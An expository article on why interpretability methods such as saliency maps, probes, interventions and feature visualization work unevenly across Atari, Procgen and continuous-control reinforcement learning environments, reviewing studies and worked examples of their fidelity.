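# Why interpretability methods transfer unevenly across reinforcement learning environments

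## Agents, environments and what it means to understand a network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most agents today use deep neural networks. Such an agent can play a video game or steer a robot arm very well even though nobody, including its developers, can explain how it chooses its actions. Interpretability researchers try to explain these choices by examining the network's internal workings. Their methods explain some agents clearly but reveal almost nothing about others that perform equally well. One possible cause is the environment, the game or simulated world in which the agent learned.

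### What the agent computes

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a list of joint angles. It chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that in many games is nearly always zero. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps until it arrives and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) gives the standard definitions of three quantities built on that sum. The value function V(s) is the expected sum from state s onward. The action-value Q(s,a) is the expected sum if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) − V(s).

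Suppose an agent facing an enemy jumps with probability 0.95 and walks on with probability 0.05. Jumping succeeds 97% of the time and walking 57%, and success gives a reward of 1. Without discounting, the state's value V is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.95, so the advantage of jumping is +0.02 and that of walking is −0.38. An explanation of V covers why the situation is promising, while an explanation of the advantage covers why the agent should jump. The two are easy to confuse because a Q-value combines V and the advantage. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) therefore tested each kind of saliency map twice, once against the Q-value, as a measure of how good the state is, and once against the advantage of the chosen action.

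Agents that see images use a convolutional network. It slides small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers combine the channels of earlier ones, and dense layers at the end turn the result into outputs. The training algorithm determines what those outputs are. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy directly, usually alongside an estimate of the value function V. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train a network with five convolutional layers, two dense layers and ten outputs, one for the value function and nine for the possible actions.

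A feature is a direction, channel or neuron in these activations that responds to something in the input. It is legible if people can describe what it responds to and an intervention on it confirms the description.

### What varies in the three families of environment

The Arcade Learning Environment emulates more than 50 games for the Atari 2600 console. The games differ greatly, but each is fixed, with the same screens, the same few sprites and so little randomness that the same moves lead to almost the same frames. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, object that a high score under these conditions may reflect either a skill or a memorized route. Atari is convenient for interpretability because the console's 128 bytes of memory hold the true state of the game, so researchers can check what a network represents against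 it. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used commented disassemblies and source code to label about 300 state variables in 22 games, including whether each brick in Breakout is present.

Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen, a set of 16 games, to counter memorization. A program generates a new level (one concrete layout) for each episode. It controls the layout, the choice of artwork, and the position and timing of enemies. The rules of a game never change, and the artwork comes from a limited stock. All 16 games use 64 × 64 color images and 15 actions.

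CoinRun is the Procgen game that matters most for interpretability. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, past saws, pacing enemies and chasms. The original version of the game shows the agent's speed as two gray squares in a corner of the image. The Procgen version leaves them out, which makes the game considerably harder. Hilton and colleagues used the original, so "CoinRun" results from different groups do not always come from the same environment.

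In continuous control, the agent moves a simulated body or a robot. Many times a second, it outputs a number for every joint, typically a torque, rather than choosing from a fixed set of actions. The physics stays constant, while the starting pose or the position of a target changes. Some training schemes also vary colors and lighting so that a policy learned in simulation will work with a real camera. The observation may be a camera image or only a list of joint angles and velocities. A list provides no image on which to draw a heatmap, so researchers have to interpret the numbers themselves. Few had tried to do this when *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reviewed the robotics literature.

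### Four kinds of method

Attribution divides one output of a network among the parts of its input or of a hidden layer. A simple method multiplies each activation by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in that activation. This fails where the output has leveled off, because the gradient there is close to zero even if the activation did much to raise the output. Integrated gradients, the variant that Hilton and colleagues applied, averages the gradient along the path from zero to the actual activation. If a is a layer's activations and F is the rest of the network, from that layer to the value function, the attribution is a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Its entries add up exactly to F(a) − F(0). Perturbation methods blur or cover a patch of the image and record how far the output moves, without using gradients. Drawing the results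 of either kind of method over the observation gives a heatmap called a saliency map. A person can read it only if the output depends on a few regions with recognizable contents, and even then it shows which regions mattered but not why.

Researchers use feature visualization to look for images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the gradient-based form at length. The researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise, so practitioners penalize such patterns or jitter the image between steps. The alternative is to collect dataset examples, which are real observations that activate the chosen part most strongly. Unlike dataset examples, optimization can separate what drives a neuron from what merely tends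 to appear alongside it. But optimization also runs the network on images that the agent never encounters, and it yields a recognizable picture only if the network's responses to those images remain orderly.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's frozen activations to predict some fact, such as which column the ball is in. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher needs labels for the fact, which simulators can often supply, and must guess in advance which facts are worth looking for.

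In an intervention, the researcher changes something inside the network and observes the effect on behavior. To delete a feature with direction v, Hilton and colleagues multiplied the weights of the following layer by the matrix I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which removes the part of any activation that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They found candidate directions by factorizing the attributions, while other groups get theirs from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Deletion is informative when the network does a job in only one place, because if it does the same job in several places, deleting one of them may change little.

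### Four ways to score legibility

The most direct way to measure interpretability is to ask people. Hilton and colleagues had two researchers rate features on whether each one consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its attribution made sense. For the same model, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other accepted 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call the process "subjective and noisy".

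Ratings can also fail to show what an explanation is useful for. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly, and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. People were right 22.5% of the time with saliency maps and 53.0% with video clips of similar moments from the agent's training, compared with 25% for guessing. The task put saliency maps at a disadvantage because they concern only the next action. People's ratings of how well they had understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly argues for measuring what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it.

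Fidelity tests check an explanation against the network, without human judges. For their randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the saliency map each time. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. On image classifiers, plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed the same and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network.

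Passing this test rules out only the worst failures, so Huber and colleagues added an insertion test for Atari agents. It starts from a fully obscured frame and uncovers the pixels the map ranks highest first, 84 at a time (about 1.2% of the image). A map scores better if the agent's original output returns faster.

Probe accuracy, the next measure, needs a baseline. Anand and colleagues scored probes by F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. In Breakout, always guessing the most common value earned 0.17, but a probe on a network with random, untrained weights earned 0.51. Much of the information a probe finds is therefore present without any training, and only the margin above 0.51 can count as evidence of learning. Even a wide margin doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in their review of the field,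 *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Targeted edits directly test whether a network uses a feature. Hilton and colleagues deleted the feature they had identified as a saw detector and ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. Deaths by saw rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed, which is strong evidence that the label was right. But when the saws were made invisible, the unedited agent died on 32.20% of levels. Deleting the feature had only about two fifths of that effect, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws, which is evidence that the label was incomplete.

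These measures can disagree. For example, an agent might play a game in which a white key and a white door stand on a black floor. A researcher computes a saliency map by multiplying each pixel's brightness by its gradient. The map highlights the key and the door, and colleagues find it convincing. The researcher then randomizes all the weights. The agent now walks into walls, but the map still highlights the key and the door, because black pixels have brightness zero and only the white objects can appear, whatever the weights are. The map has a high human rating but almost no fidelity. A probe might read the key's position from either network, and only an edit would show whether the trained agent relied on it.

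In this example the plain background distorts the measure of legibility, so an environment can affect that measure as well as legibility itself. Adebayo and colleagues observed this effect when they found that the shapes in the input dominated maps of this kind, most of all for handwritten digits on an empty background. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of visual explanations for time series, cites a later result by Yona and Greenfeld that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the distribution of the data.

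### The problem of confounded comparisons

A standard Atari agent receives four gray frames at a time, has three convolutional layers, and is trained with DQN on a fixed game. The CoinRun agent of Hilton and colleagues receives a single color frame, has five convolutional layers, and was trained with PPO on a continual supply of new levels. If the CoinRun agent turns out to be easier to interpret, any of these differences could be the reason. The number of layers alone had a visible effect. Hilton and colleagues report that cutting it from twelve to five gathered the object-detecting features into one layer, whereas before they had been spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable features.

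The algorithm matters too. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collected agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 games, all with the same input format and convolutional layers. In the game Seaquest, it reports a neuron that fires for submarines in an agent trained with Ape-X, a relative of DQN, but no such neuron in agents produced by two evolutionary algorithms. The environment cannot explain this difference, but the algorithm may not fully explain it either, because the agents also played differently and visited different parts of the game.

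Isolating one environmental property requires keeping everything else fixed, which is difficult. Researchers can't simply reuse the usual Atari network on Procgen, because Cobbe and colleagues found that it almost completely fails to train there. Experiments within one game, such as training otherwise identical CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels, come much closer to isolating a single property. But even within a game, reducing the number of levels can also make the reward sparse. In eight of the Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues could pick a single difficult level on which random play almost never reaches a reward, and PPO trained on that level alone still scored zero after 200 million steps.

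## Saliency maps on Atari: what they show and how they vary from game to game

Most work on saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents uses Atari games, whose screens seem to suit the method. A few sprites move over a plain background, so a bright spot on the heatmap usually falls on something recognizable, such as a ball, a ghost or the score. It is harder to find out whether the network uses that object in the way the map suggests. The answer has varied from game to game, and also with the training algorithm and the method used to produce the map.

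### Making a map by blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) introduced a method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that much later work uses or criticizes. They trained agents with A3C, an algorithm whose network outputs a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the value function V (the critic). The network received one 80 × 80 pixel grayscale frame at a time and kept a memory of earlier frames.

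To measure how much one spot on the current frame I matters, they make a blurred copy A of the whole frame and mix it into the original around that spot only: I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M. The mask M is strongest at the chosen spot and fades out over several pixels. In Pong, this can turn the ball into a smear, so that the frame no longer gives its exact position. They then run the network again on I′, leaving its memory of earlier frames unchanged, and compute the score

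S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖².

Here π stands for the logits, the raw outputs (one per action) that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The formula squares the change in each logit, adds up the squares and halves the total. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 runs for one frame, then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen. Replacing π with V gives a second map, for the critic.

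"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" uses blurring because a gray square would add edges and colors that the network might respond to. The paper also reports that gradient maps are hard to read, and suggests that a gradient can point toward changes that no real screen would contain.

The effect of blurring depends on the environment. A large area of a single color looks the same after blurring, so I′ equals I there and the score is zero whatever the network has learned. Atari maps therefore look neat partly because the screens contain large areas of a single color. For the same reason, the maps can't show that an empty stretch of screen matters to the agent, for instance because it is safe to move into.

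### A flaw in the score and two remedies

Suppose an agent has two actions with logits (2, 1), so that it takes the first with probability 0.73. Blurring the ball changes the logits to (1, 1). The saliency is S = ½(1² + 0²) = 0.5, and the probability of the first action falls to 0.50. Blurring the score display changes the logits to (1, 0), which gives S = ½(1² + 1²) = 1. But the probability is still 0.73, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. The map therefore gives the score display twice the weight of the ball, although only blurring the ball changes the agent's action probabilities.

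Occlusion sensitivity, an older method from image classification, slides a square of one color, such as black, across the frame and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action a drops: S = Q(I, a) − Q(I′, a). It uses only this output instead of adding up changes in all of them. If the numbers in the example are Q-values, both changes lower the chosen action's value from 2 to 1, so the ball and the score display each get a saliency of 1. This is reasonable as an explanation of why the situation is good, since hiding the score display lowered the values of both actions, but it is still misleading as an explanation of why the agent chose one action over the other.

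Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to explain the choice. It first converts the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax and computes Δp, the fall in the chosen action's probability. It then looks at the remaining actions on their own and measures how much their probabilities relative to each other have shifted, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when nothing has shifted. The two parts combine as

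K = 1/(1 + D) and S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

With two actions, only one remains besides the one being explained, so D = 0 and K = 1. Hiding the ball then gives a saliency of 2 × 0.23/1.23 = 0.38, and hiding the score display gives 0.

| | Hiding the ball: (2, 1) → (1, 1) | Hiding the score display: (2, 1) → (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen action | 0.73 → 0.50 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Score of Greydanus and colleagues | 0.5 | 1 |
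| Occlusion sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| SARFA | 0.38 | 0 |

K matters when there are more actions. In a chess position that Puri and colleagues discuss, the engine moves its bishop to b6. Removing one black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't change the value of the move played. Because removing the pawn changes the move probabilities, the earlier methods highlight it, while SARFA gives it a lower saliency score.

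Puri and colleagues also used chess for their test with people. Forty club-level players solved 57% of a set of puzzles without help and 72% with SARFA maps of the engine's move. With maps made using Greydanus and colleagues' formula, they solved only 41%, apparently because the maps highlighted pieces that had nothing to do with the tactic. This result shows that a map can be worse than none. However, the test measures whether highlights help people find a good move, not whether they accurately reflect how the engine chose it. For Atari, Puri and colleagues show only example frames from three games, in which SARFA's highlights cover less of the screen.

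### What the maps highlighted in each game

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps for six games. In Pong, their agent won over 95% of its games with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. While the agent prepared this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the shot, the map highlighted only the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that works because the opponent and the ball are fully predictable.

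In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent fired at it, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien shortly before the reward. In Breakout, good players dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball bounces behind it. The critic's map was nearly blank at first, but the far left of the wall lit up within 20 frames and stayed lit for the next 70.

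The A3C agents played the other three games worse than people do, and their saliency maps highlighted landmarks. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the corridors but missed a ghost. In Frostbite, where the agent has to leap between ice floes, they highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next floe. In the racing game Enduro, they highlighted distant mountains instead of the car ahead.

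*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) reports comparable differences between games using Grad-CAM, a method that needs no blurring. Grad-CAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the chosen action's logit, then adds the channels up. The Pong agent in this study also appeared to ignore the ball for most of the game. Its results support this reading, since it won all 100 games by the maximum 21 points. In BeamRider, a shooting game, the map highlighted the display of remaining torpedoes, and the agent chose an action that fires a torpedo in 219 of 300 frames, whether or not there was a suitable target. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the map did not highlight the oxygen bar, and the agent never learned to surface and died when the oxygen ran out.

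The maps give readable accounts that differ by game, but the games differed both in what was on the screen and in how well the agents played them. Skill alone changes a map. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compared agents' maps with recordings of where people look, and found that the two grew more alike as the agents trained and their scores rose. A map from a badly played game may therefore look odd because the agent is bad at the game, in which case the environment affects the map only indirectly, by making some things hard to learn.

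### A benchmark in which no method won

Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods on the same agents: blurring, occlusion sensitivity, SARFA, RISE and LIME. RISE covers the frame with many random masks and gives each pixel the average Q-value of the frames in which it stayed visible. LIME cuts the frame into patches of similar pixels, blacks out combinations of patches and fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from which patches are present. They tested LIME with three algorithms for cutting up the frame.

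They trained a DQN on each of four games and took 1,000 states from each. The DQNs played Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Frostbite and Pac-Man (their name for Ms. Pac-Man) badly, so here too a difference between games may be due to a difference in the agents' skill.

In the randomization test, most methods did as well as the best gradient methods do on image classifiers. The exception was the blurring method, whose maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer, even though that layer influences the decision most directly. They tried to fix this by replacing the blur with black, which made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion sensitivity does, made the maps depend much more on the learned weights. The problem is therefore that the blurring method's score sums over all actions. This may be a bigger problem for a DQN than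 for the A3C agents for which Greydanus and colleagues designed the score, because a DQN's outputs all move together whenever the state's value changes. LIME failed on one of the three measures of similarity, probably because the outlines of its patches are the same for every network.

In the insertion test, a good map quickly restores the agent's output after the frame is hidden. Huber and colleagues ran the test with the frame hidden by black and by random noise. The table gives the best method in each case for the Q-value and the advantage, with the score of a randomly generated map in parentheses. Some scores are negative because the agents gave very low values to a fully hidden frame.

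| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (played badly) | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Frostbite (played badly) | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Random map 0.40 |
| Breakout (played well) | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
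| Space Invaders (played well) | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | Random map 0.89 |

When the frame starts black, the methods clearly beat a random map, and the highest-scoring methods are mostly those whose design suits the quantity being measured. SARFA scored highest on the advantage in three games. Occlusion sensitivity scored highest on the Q-value in the two badly played games and came close to the leaders in Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues noticed that none of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted the score display, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The score helps predict the value of a state but seldom affects which move is best.

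SARFA's result is harder to interpret because the appendix of Huber and colleagues defines K as the divergence D instead of 1/(1 + D). This would raise the scores of regions that disturb the other actions, when the method is meant to lower them. If their code followed the printed formula, they tested a different method from the one Puri and colleagues proposed.

With noise, the advantage results are much weaker. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map beat the main version of every method. The margin was tiny (0.40 against 0.38 in Frostbite, with standard deviations of 1.2), so the methods' maps were about as good as random ones.

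The cause was a mismatch between how the saliency method altered the image and how the test did. When Huber and colleagues made the occlusion squares gray instead of black, occlusion sensitivity ranked first on the Q-value under noise in Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders. SARFA with blur instead of black rose to 0.73 on the advantage in Frostbite. Both modified methods fell to about the level of a random map when the test used black. A map thus records how the network reacts to one way of altering the image, and may be a poor guide to how it reacts to others. The standard tests also alter images in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that the original insertion test starts from a blurred image, while its companion, the deletion test, sets pixels to zero.

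Atari partly avoids this problem because most of its games have a black or nearly black background. Painting an object black comes close to removing it from the game, so the agent might really encounter the resulting screen. Environments with textured scenery have no neutral color like this, so results obtained with black squares on Atari give little reason to expect the same results there.

Breakout was the exception to most of these patterns. LIME variants led on three of the four measures there, and scores varied more from state to state than in the other games. Huber and colleagues had tuned the methods' settings on ten states from Pac-Man, so the settings may have suited Breakout less well. With only four games, two of them played badly, there is too little evidence to tell whether this explains the difference.

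### Testing the stories told about maps

An insertion test checks which pixels matter, but the claims researchers base on saliency maps are usually about what the agent is trying to do. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 such claims from 11 papers, all about Atari games. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only three came with an experiment to test it. Some could not have been tested at all. For example, one claim was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would refute it.

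The researchers tested three of their own claims with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set any part of the game's state. The network's response is easier to interpret in ToyBox because it draws every changed screen by the game's own rules, while blurring produces screens that the game could never draw. They trained the agents with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and used gradient maps, blurring maps and maps that mask whole objects in the tests.

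Researchers claimed from a saliency map that a Breakout agent aims the ball at tunnels. If it does, moving the wall sideways should move the highlight along with the tunnel. Instead, the highlight weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle with the wall did not restore the pattern. So the network does not respond to tunnels in every position. It may still use a tunnel in its usual place, since Breakout always begins with the same wall and an agent that always digs on the same side doesn't need a general concept of a tunnel. On this reading, the researchers generalized too far from a map that had marked the correct location.

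In Amidar, a maze game in which the player walks along every passage while avoiding enemies, the score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score as a clock to look up its next move. They reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down, with 50 runs for each change. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, and some did much more harm than others. But the brightness of the display stayed almost the same throughout. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The agent did depend on the display, as the map suggested, but the map did not show how the agent used it or which changes would do the most harm.

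The last claim was that enemies become brighter on the saliency map as they approach the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, this relation was weak or absent for most of the five enemies. For one enemy it was clear and in the expected direction, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and brightness, and a viewer who watched that enemy would have found the claim convincing. But when Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions directly, all five correlations fell between −0.063 and 0.039, so distance did not produce the pattern seen in ordinary play.

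Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that even a perfect map of the regions behind an action may not reveal the agent's goal. For example, if one agent has learned to catch balls and another to avoid them, both might move right in the same state, the first to reach a ball in the middle and the second to get away from a ball on the left. A method that looks for the regions behind the action would give both the same map. This fits the earlier finding that people shown saliency maps identified an agent's goal no better than by guessing. Yang and colleagues instead train a mask that preserves the agent's reward, even if its action changes. This mask better reflects the purpose of the behavior, but it is a less faithful account of what the network computes because it may leave out regions the network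 responds to.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool for finding hypotheses that an experiment can then test. In Amidar, for example, the idea of scrambling the score display came from seeing it highlighted on a saliency map.

The best evidence for this use comes from agents with a known defect. Greydanus and colleagues encoded an expert player's move in a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. They trained one set of agents to copy the expert with these hints and a control set with random hints. Both sets played at or above human level, and nobody could tell them apart by their play. The saliency maps distinguished the two sets in all three games tested, because they highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that relied on them.

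Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of both kinds of agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 35.5% chose the control agent and 48.4% chose the one that depended on hints. With maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% chose the hint-dependent one. Some of the gain could come from watching the agents a second time, but most of the students also named the hint pixels as the hint-dependent agent's main source of information.

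A saliency map could easily reveal this false cue because the cue had its own place on the screen. Altered versions of Atari games show that agents also rely on cues in the same place as the real objects, such as the objects' color or usual movements. A saliency map of the original game looks the same whether or not the agent relies on these cues.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the advice to explore first and test afterwards into a routine. They computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output backward through the network to the pixels. They then added up the attribution inside each object to get its fraction of the total, averaged these fractions over 50 frames and tracked them through training. They did this with ten agents for each of four algorithms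 in Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man.

In Breakout, attribution at first shifted similarly in all the agents, from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, but it later diverged. The bricks ended up with about 60% of the attribution in agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20% in those trained with A2C or PPO. Beylier and colleagues tested this difference by changing the color of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the others lost almost none. Recoloring the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

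The differences between algorithms appeared in all four games, even among agents that scored equally well, and three other saliency methods gave the same differences. We can therefore learn little about the games by comparing maps from A3C agents in one study with maps from DQN agents in another. Beylier and colleagues also kept the algorithm fixed and varied the environment, using versions of Pong with the same images but different rewards. A second ball was worth nothing in one version, but in another the agent earned a reward for hitting it with the paddle. The trained A2C agents had almost completely distinct attribution profiles in the two versions. When they could reach only one ball, they mostly went for the one with more attribution, and swapping the balls' colors made no difference. So changing the reward rule alone can change a saliency map.

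The method needs a list of objects in advance and frames in which they are all visible and do not overlap. It also does not show relations between objects, such as the distance to an enemy, so the Amidar claim about approaching enemies would be hard even to express with it.

Other recent evaluations judge attributions by different standards. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tests attributions for a camera-guided robot by hiding the highlighted inputs and running the whole task again, then measuring whether the robot succeeds rather than how one action changes. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow. Its memory and screen match those of a standard emulator exactly in all 64 games they tried. Researchers can now use an attribution method to identify which byte of memory produced a given pixel and check the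 result against the known wiring. But only the console is fully understood, and the network that plays on it is as opaque as before. Good results would show that a method can recover a complex mechanism, but they would not confirm any particular map of an agent.

### Building the map into the agent

Some researchers design networks that produce a saliency map as they run. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) starts from a problem with ordinary convolutional networks. Their filters overlap, so one object shows up in several neighboring cells of a later layer. An attention map computed in that layer is therefore shifted or doubled when it is enlarged to the size of the screen.

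Their network begins with non-overlapping filters that divide the 84 × 84 frame into a 14 × 14 grid of tiles. A small subnetwork gives each tile a number eᵢ, and a softmax turns these numbers into weights αᵢ, which add up to 1 and form the saliency map. The network multiplies each tile's features by its weight before passing them to ordinary overlapping layers, which learn the game more efficiently. On 57 Atari games, agents with this design scored about as well as those with a conventional network plus attention.

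Pham and Cangelosi report clear and accurate maps in all 57 games. With an earlier attention design called S3TA, they found maps that looked random in games such as Boxing, Ice Hockey and Crazy Climber, even though the agents had learned to play them. If so, some of the variation between Atari games comes from the network's architecture and would disappear with a better one. But the evidence is weak, because they judged the maps by eye and did not test whether hiding a highlighted tile changes the agent's behavior. A tile's weight measures how much of its content reaches the later layers, which may not use it.

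A more drastic design, used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), masks the background so that the network sees only the objects. The resulting agents are much more robust to changes in a game's appearance. The background can no longer mislead them, so a saliency map has fewer places to highlight. Masking does not fix how agents use the remaining objects, however. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that agents with object-based inputs still relied on shortcuts when a game's rules changed.

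Even with the non-overlapping filters, the environment could make the maps hard to read. In Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, some of Pham and Cangelosi's agents ended up doing nothing and earned no reward. The screen then stayed still, the network received nothing new to learn from, and the maps blurred. Pham and Cangelosi had to repeat the training several times to get agents with readable maps.

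## Simple images and the failure of gradient-based feature visualization

A saliency map shows where on the screen a network is sensitive, while gradient-based feature visualization is meant to show what each part of the network responds to. Feature visualization often produces recognizable pictures from networks trained on photographs, but from game-playing agents it has mostly produced noise or blurs of color. One possible cause is visual regularity, the degree to which observations consist of a few repeated shapes, colors and positions. The same regularity helps make Atari saliency maps look neat.

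### Climbing the gradient of an activation

Let f(x) be the activation of the chosen neuron or channel when the network receives the image x. Starting from noise, the researcher repeats the update

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x,

where η is a small step size. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, this resembles ordinary training, except that the image changes and the weights stay the same. The procedure finds a local maximum, so the picture depends on the starting noise and on any constraints the researcher adds.

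*Feature Visualization* traces part of the noise in unconstrained images to layers that skip or pool pixels, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Jittering, rotating or rescaling the image between steps reduces this noise because only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A learned prior is a stronger constraint, since it restricts the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. Stronger constraints give more realistic images but make it harder to tell whether the realism comes from the network under study or from the constraint.

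With GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, milder remedies such as jitter are enough to reveal fur, curves and several kinds of ball. A plausible reason is that photographs of dogs differ in pose, lighting and background, so no small group of pixels identifies a dog in all of them. The network therefore needs features that respond to texture and shape over larger areas, and an image must contain some of that texture or shape to activate such a feature strongly.

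Even on photographs, the method works only moderately well. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people had to pick which of two images strongly activated a given channel. They were right 82% of the time after studying synthetic images and 92% after studying real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether a visualization of a cat unit, for example, activates the same units in each layer as real photographs of cats do. They found that the network processes visualizations largely along different paths. Researchers continue to improve the method. *VITAL* (2025), for example, matches the statistics of the synthetic image to those of real ones, and people in its user studies found the results easier to understand.

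### Three attempts on game-playing agents

Such and colleagues began with the weights of the filters in the first convolutional layer, which can be viewed as small pictures. In image classifiers, some of these filters nearly always become crisp edge detectors. In the Atari agents, edge detectors appeared only sometimes, and never as crisply. In games the agents had failed to learn, such as Venture, the filters looked closer to random. Such and colleagues suggest that Atari screens lack the visual complexity of natural images.

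They then optimized synthetic inputs for agents trained with DQN and with Rainbow, an improved DQN. Each input was a stack of four 84 × 84 frames that started as noise. Jitter was usually the only constraint, but for some images they also penalized differences between neighboring pixels and rewarded zero values in unused pixels. In Pong, the inputs for the last convolutional layer contained vertical lines that look like paddles and small blobs that look like balls. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one of the three Rainbow neurons shown seemed to capture the lanes.

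Other synthetic inputs made sense only alongside real frames. The input for one Rainbow neuron in Seaquest contained objects that blink from frame to frame. In real frames, this neuron responded most when the submarine was blinking because it was about to run out of oxygen. The synthetic input for another neuron in the same layer remained unclear, although real frames linked that neuron to the submarine approaching the surface.

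In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried to optimize images for a DQN agent using total variation penalties, Gaussian blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling, cropping and a specialized gradient-smoothing method. Every variant converged to a fooling image, which strongly activates its target but looks nothing like the game. They concluded that the agent's features are too simple to reconstruct a typical frame.

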